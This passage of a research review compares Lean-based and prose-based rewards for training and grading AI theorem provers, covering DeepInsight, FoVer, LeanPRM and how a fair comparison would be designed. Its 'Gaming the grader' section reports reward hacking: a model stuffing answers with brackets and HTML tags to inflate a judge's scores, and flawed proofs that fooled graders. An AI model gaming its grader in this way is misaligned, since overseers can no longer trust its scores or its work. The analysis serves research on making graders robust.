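The developers of the Lean provers discussed earlier rarely tested their models' prose. In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded proofs by two of DeepSeek's provers as baselines for their own method, DeepInsight. DeepInsight first trains a model to name the key techniques, sketch the proof and then write it. It then applies reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-R1 as the grader. The choice of techniques counts for 30% of R1's score, logical validity for 30%, completeness for 25% and clarity for 15%.

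R1 also marked the final proofs, using problems from three competition collections. All the models in the table have 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Main training | Average score for prose proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | General | 25.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Mathematics | 24.92 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Lean rewards | 24.36 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean rewards | 24.39 |
| DeepInsight before reinforcement learning | Imitation of structured proofs | 25.83 |
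| DeepInsight | The same, then R1's scores as reward | 34.32 |

The two Lean provers did about as well as the general models. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the provers and the Qwen models have different origins, and Lean training could have improved a weaker model or harmed a stronger one. Grading proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before and after its reinforcement learning would have been far more informative, and the *FormalMATH* study had already used both versions.

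R1 both trained DeepInsight's model and graded it, which makes the score less reliable. However, Wang and colleagues also publish averages that include grades from o3-mini, which wasn't used in training. These averages imply that o3-mini's grades rose by 9.3 points during reinforcement learning and R1's by 8.5, so the model hadn't merely learned R1's quirks.

Human reviewers then audited 160 proofs and found that the automatic grader was too generous at the top of the scale and slightly too harsh at the bottom. Proofs that the grader marked between 0.8 and 1 averaged 0.84 from the grader and 0.79 from the reviewers. Moving a typical proof from the lowest fifth of the scale to the middle fifth would raise the grader's mark by 0.38 and the human mark by 0.31, so nearly a fifth of the apparent gain would be grading error.

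### Training the grader on formal checks

A proof assistant can also produce the examples that a grader learns from. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their version of this FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. A PRM, or process reward model, is a grader that scores each step of a solution.

FoVer starts with formal reasoning, where accurate labels are easy to produce. Small models wrote step-by-step solutions to logic problems, which Z3 checked, and formal proofs for school word problems, which Isabelle checked. These checks labelled 40,000 steps, half as correct and half as incorrect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to classify each step as correct or incorrect, then tested both models on ordinary prose.

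On the 12 reasoning benchmarks, a model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and the grader picked the one whose weakest step scored highest. FoVer training raised the average share of correct answers from 57.0% to 60.5% with the Llama grader and from 62.6% to 63.9% with the Qwen grader. Much of the Llama grader's gain came from tasks unlike the training data, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

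ProcessBench comes closer to measuring rigor because people have marked the first wrong step in each solution. Its score is the chance that a grader rates a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Training on formal steps with FoVer helped these graders find errors in prose, raising the average score from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

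Kamoi and colleagues suggest that this transfer works because a grader gives the same kind of output, a verdict of correct or incorrect, for formal and informal text. A model trained to write formal proofs has to write very differently in prose, and they cite earlier work in which such training transferred poorly. If they are right, Lean's verdicts may improve informal proofs more when used to train graders than when used to reward provers.

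No model in the FoVer study learned to write better proofs. The graders only chose among solutions that other models had already written, and the 12 benchmarks scored the answers. The labels also record whether a step follows, not whether the text explains why. Proof B's claim that the product is "clearly" divisible by 6 follows from what precedes it, so labels of this kind wouldn't teach a grader to object. The graders can also be too strict. After FoVer training, the Llama grader lowered its score for one step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the solution had rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which didn't harm the result.

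*LeanPRM* (2026) brings the method closer to mathematical prose by using Lean to label every step of 10,634 natural-language proofs, without autoformalization. Graders trained on these labels beat graders trained on human labels from PRM800K, an older dataset, on four of five benchmarks, and also picked better proofs. Lean is needed only to make the training data. But the study has no grader trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. Claude made all the mistakes in the study's proofs, so they may not include faults common in other models' proofs.

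### Gaming the grader

Picking one of seven finished proofs gives a model little opportunity to exploit a grader's mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives it far more, because any mistake the grader makes consistently becomes a way to earn reward. The clearest demonstration, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), involves answers rather than proofs. A model was trained on school word problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge's scores climbed sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to fill its responses with extra brackets and HTML tags. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point prevented the worst of this, as did keeping training away from regions where small changes in the model sharply alter the reward.

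The evidence is weaker for proof graders. Qu and colleagues looked for gaming in QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of it. They checked against Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmarks, but the model was trained against a smaller grader, GPT-OSS-20B. They could therefore have missed exploits that work only on GPT-OSS-20B, although such exploits wouldn't raise Gemini's marks.

Their human evaluator found proofs that had fooled the graders. On a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO, Gemini gave full marks to a long calculation that QED-Nano produced using a search procedure, but the evaluator gave it 0. The proof introduced D as a point, redefined it as a constant, and later treated D² as equal to that constant. It also skipped a major computation with the words "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that". Another proof needed arctanh to be convex between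 −1 and 1, which it isn't. The model claimed to prove this by computing the first derivative and calling it the second. A verifier missed the error, but Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of that step.

The researchers don't consider the geometry proof deliberate gaming, because other models tried similar calculations. But if graders penalize errors less in pages of algebra than in a short argument, reinforcement learning will favor the algebra even without any intent to game the grader. The evaluator noted QED-Nano's strong preference for computation in geometry, but nobody has tested whether the grader caused it.

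Marking schemes also have loopholes. For the last problem of the 2025 IMO, ProofBench's scheme gives one point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, a step the evaluator considered too trivial to earn credit. If a scheme used in training has such a point and no attempt in the group earns any other marks, GRPO's rescaling makes the restatement the only signal for that problem, and the model would learn to write restatements that look like progress.

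Developers have several ways to make a grader harder to fool, but these only help with faults that some model in the system can detect. DeepSeekMath-V2 retrains its verifier on the generator's latest proofs and uses the meta-verifier to discourage invented criticisms. Nemotron requires two differently trained models to agree. Qu and colleagues propose tightening the marking schemes as training goes on. Lean-based training has a similar problem, as LongCat-Flash-Prover's fake proofs showed, but there a stricter program could identify the fakes. For prose, the last resort is an expert with time to read the proof, and even QED-Nano's evaluator trusted the automatic grader on one long coordinate calculation.

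### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Published results for Lean-based and prose-based rewards come from different models, problems and graders, so readers can learn little about the rewards by comparing scores. A fair comparison would start with copies of one model and give both the same imitation stage or none. Otherwise imitation could obscure the effect of the reward, as it nearly did for QED-Nano on IMO-ProofBench.

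Both copies would need the same problems, each with a checked Lean statement and a marking scheme. This requirement gives Lean an advantage because it excludes problems that are hard to formalize, so the experimenters should report how many were excluded. They should also select problems by difficulty without using either reward. Qu et al. and Moshkov et al. both kept problems that their starting models sometimes solved, according to a learned grader. Doing the same here would bias the comparison towards problems on which learned graders give varied marks.

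Compute is harder to equalize. In Nemotron's training, judging took 16 of 272 nodes, or about 6%. A Lean reward requires translation and proof search, which could take much more. The experiment should therefore report results both at equal numbers of attempts, where the Lean copy would use more compute, and at equal compute, where it would get fewer attempts. The same language model should serve as the translator in one arm and the grader in the other, because a Lean pipeline built on GPT-4o would probably do worse than a 2026 grader for reasons unrelated to Lean.

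People who don't know which copy wrote which proof should give the final marks. Lean can't do the marking because one copy was trained to satisfy it. A panel of language models would be biased toward the other copy, because it is likely to miss the same faults as the grader that trained that copy, as both sets of models did on Problems 3 and 6.
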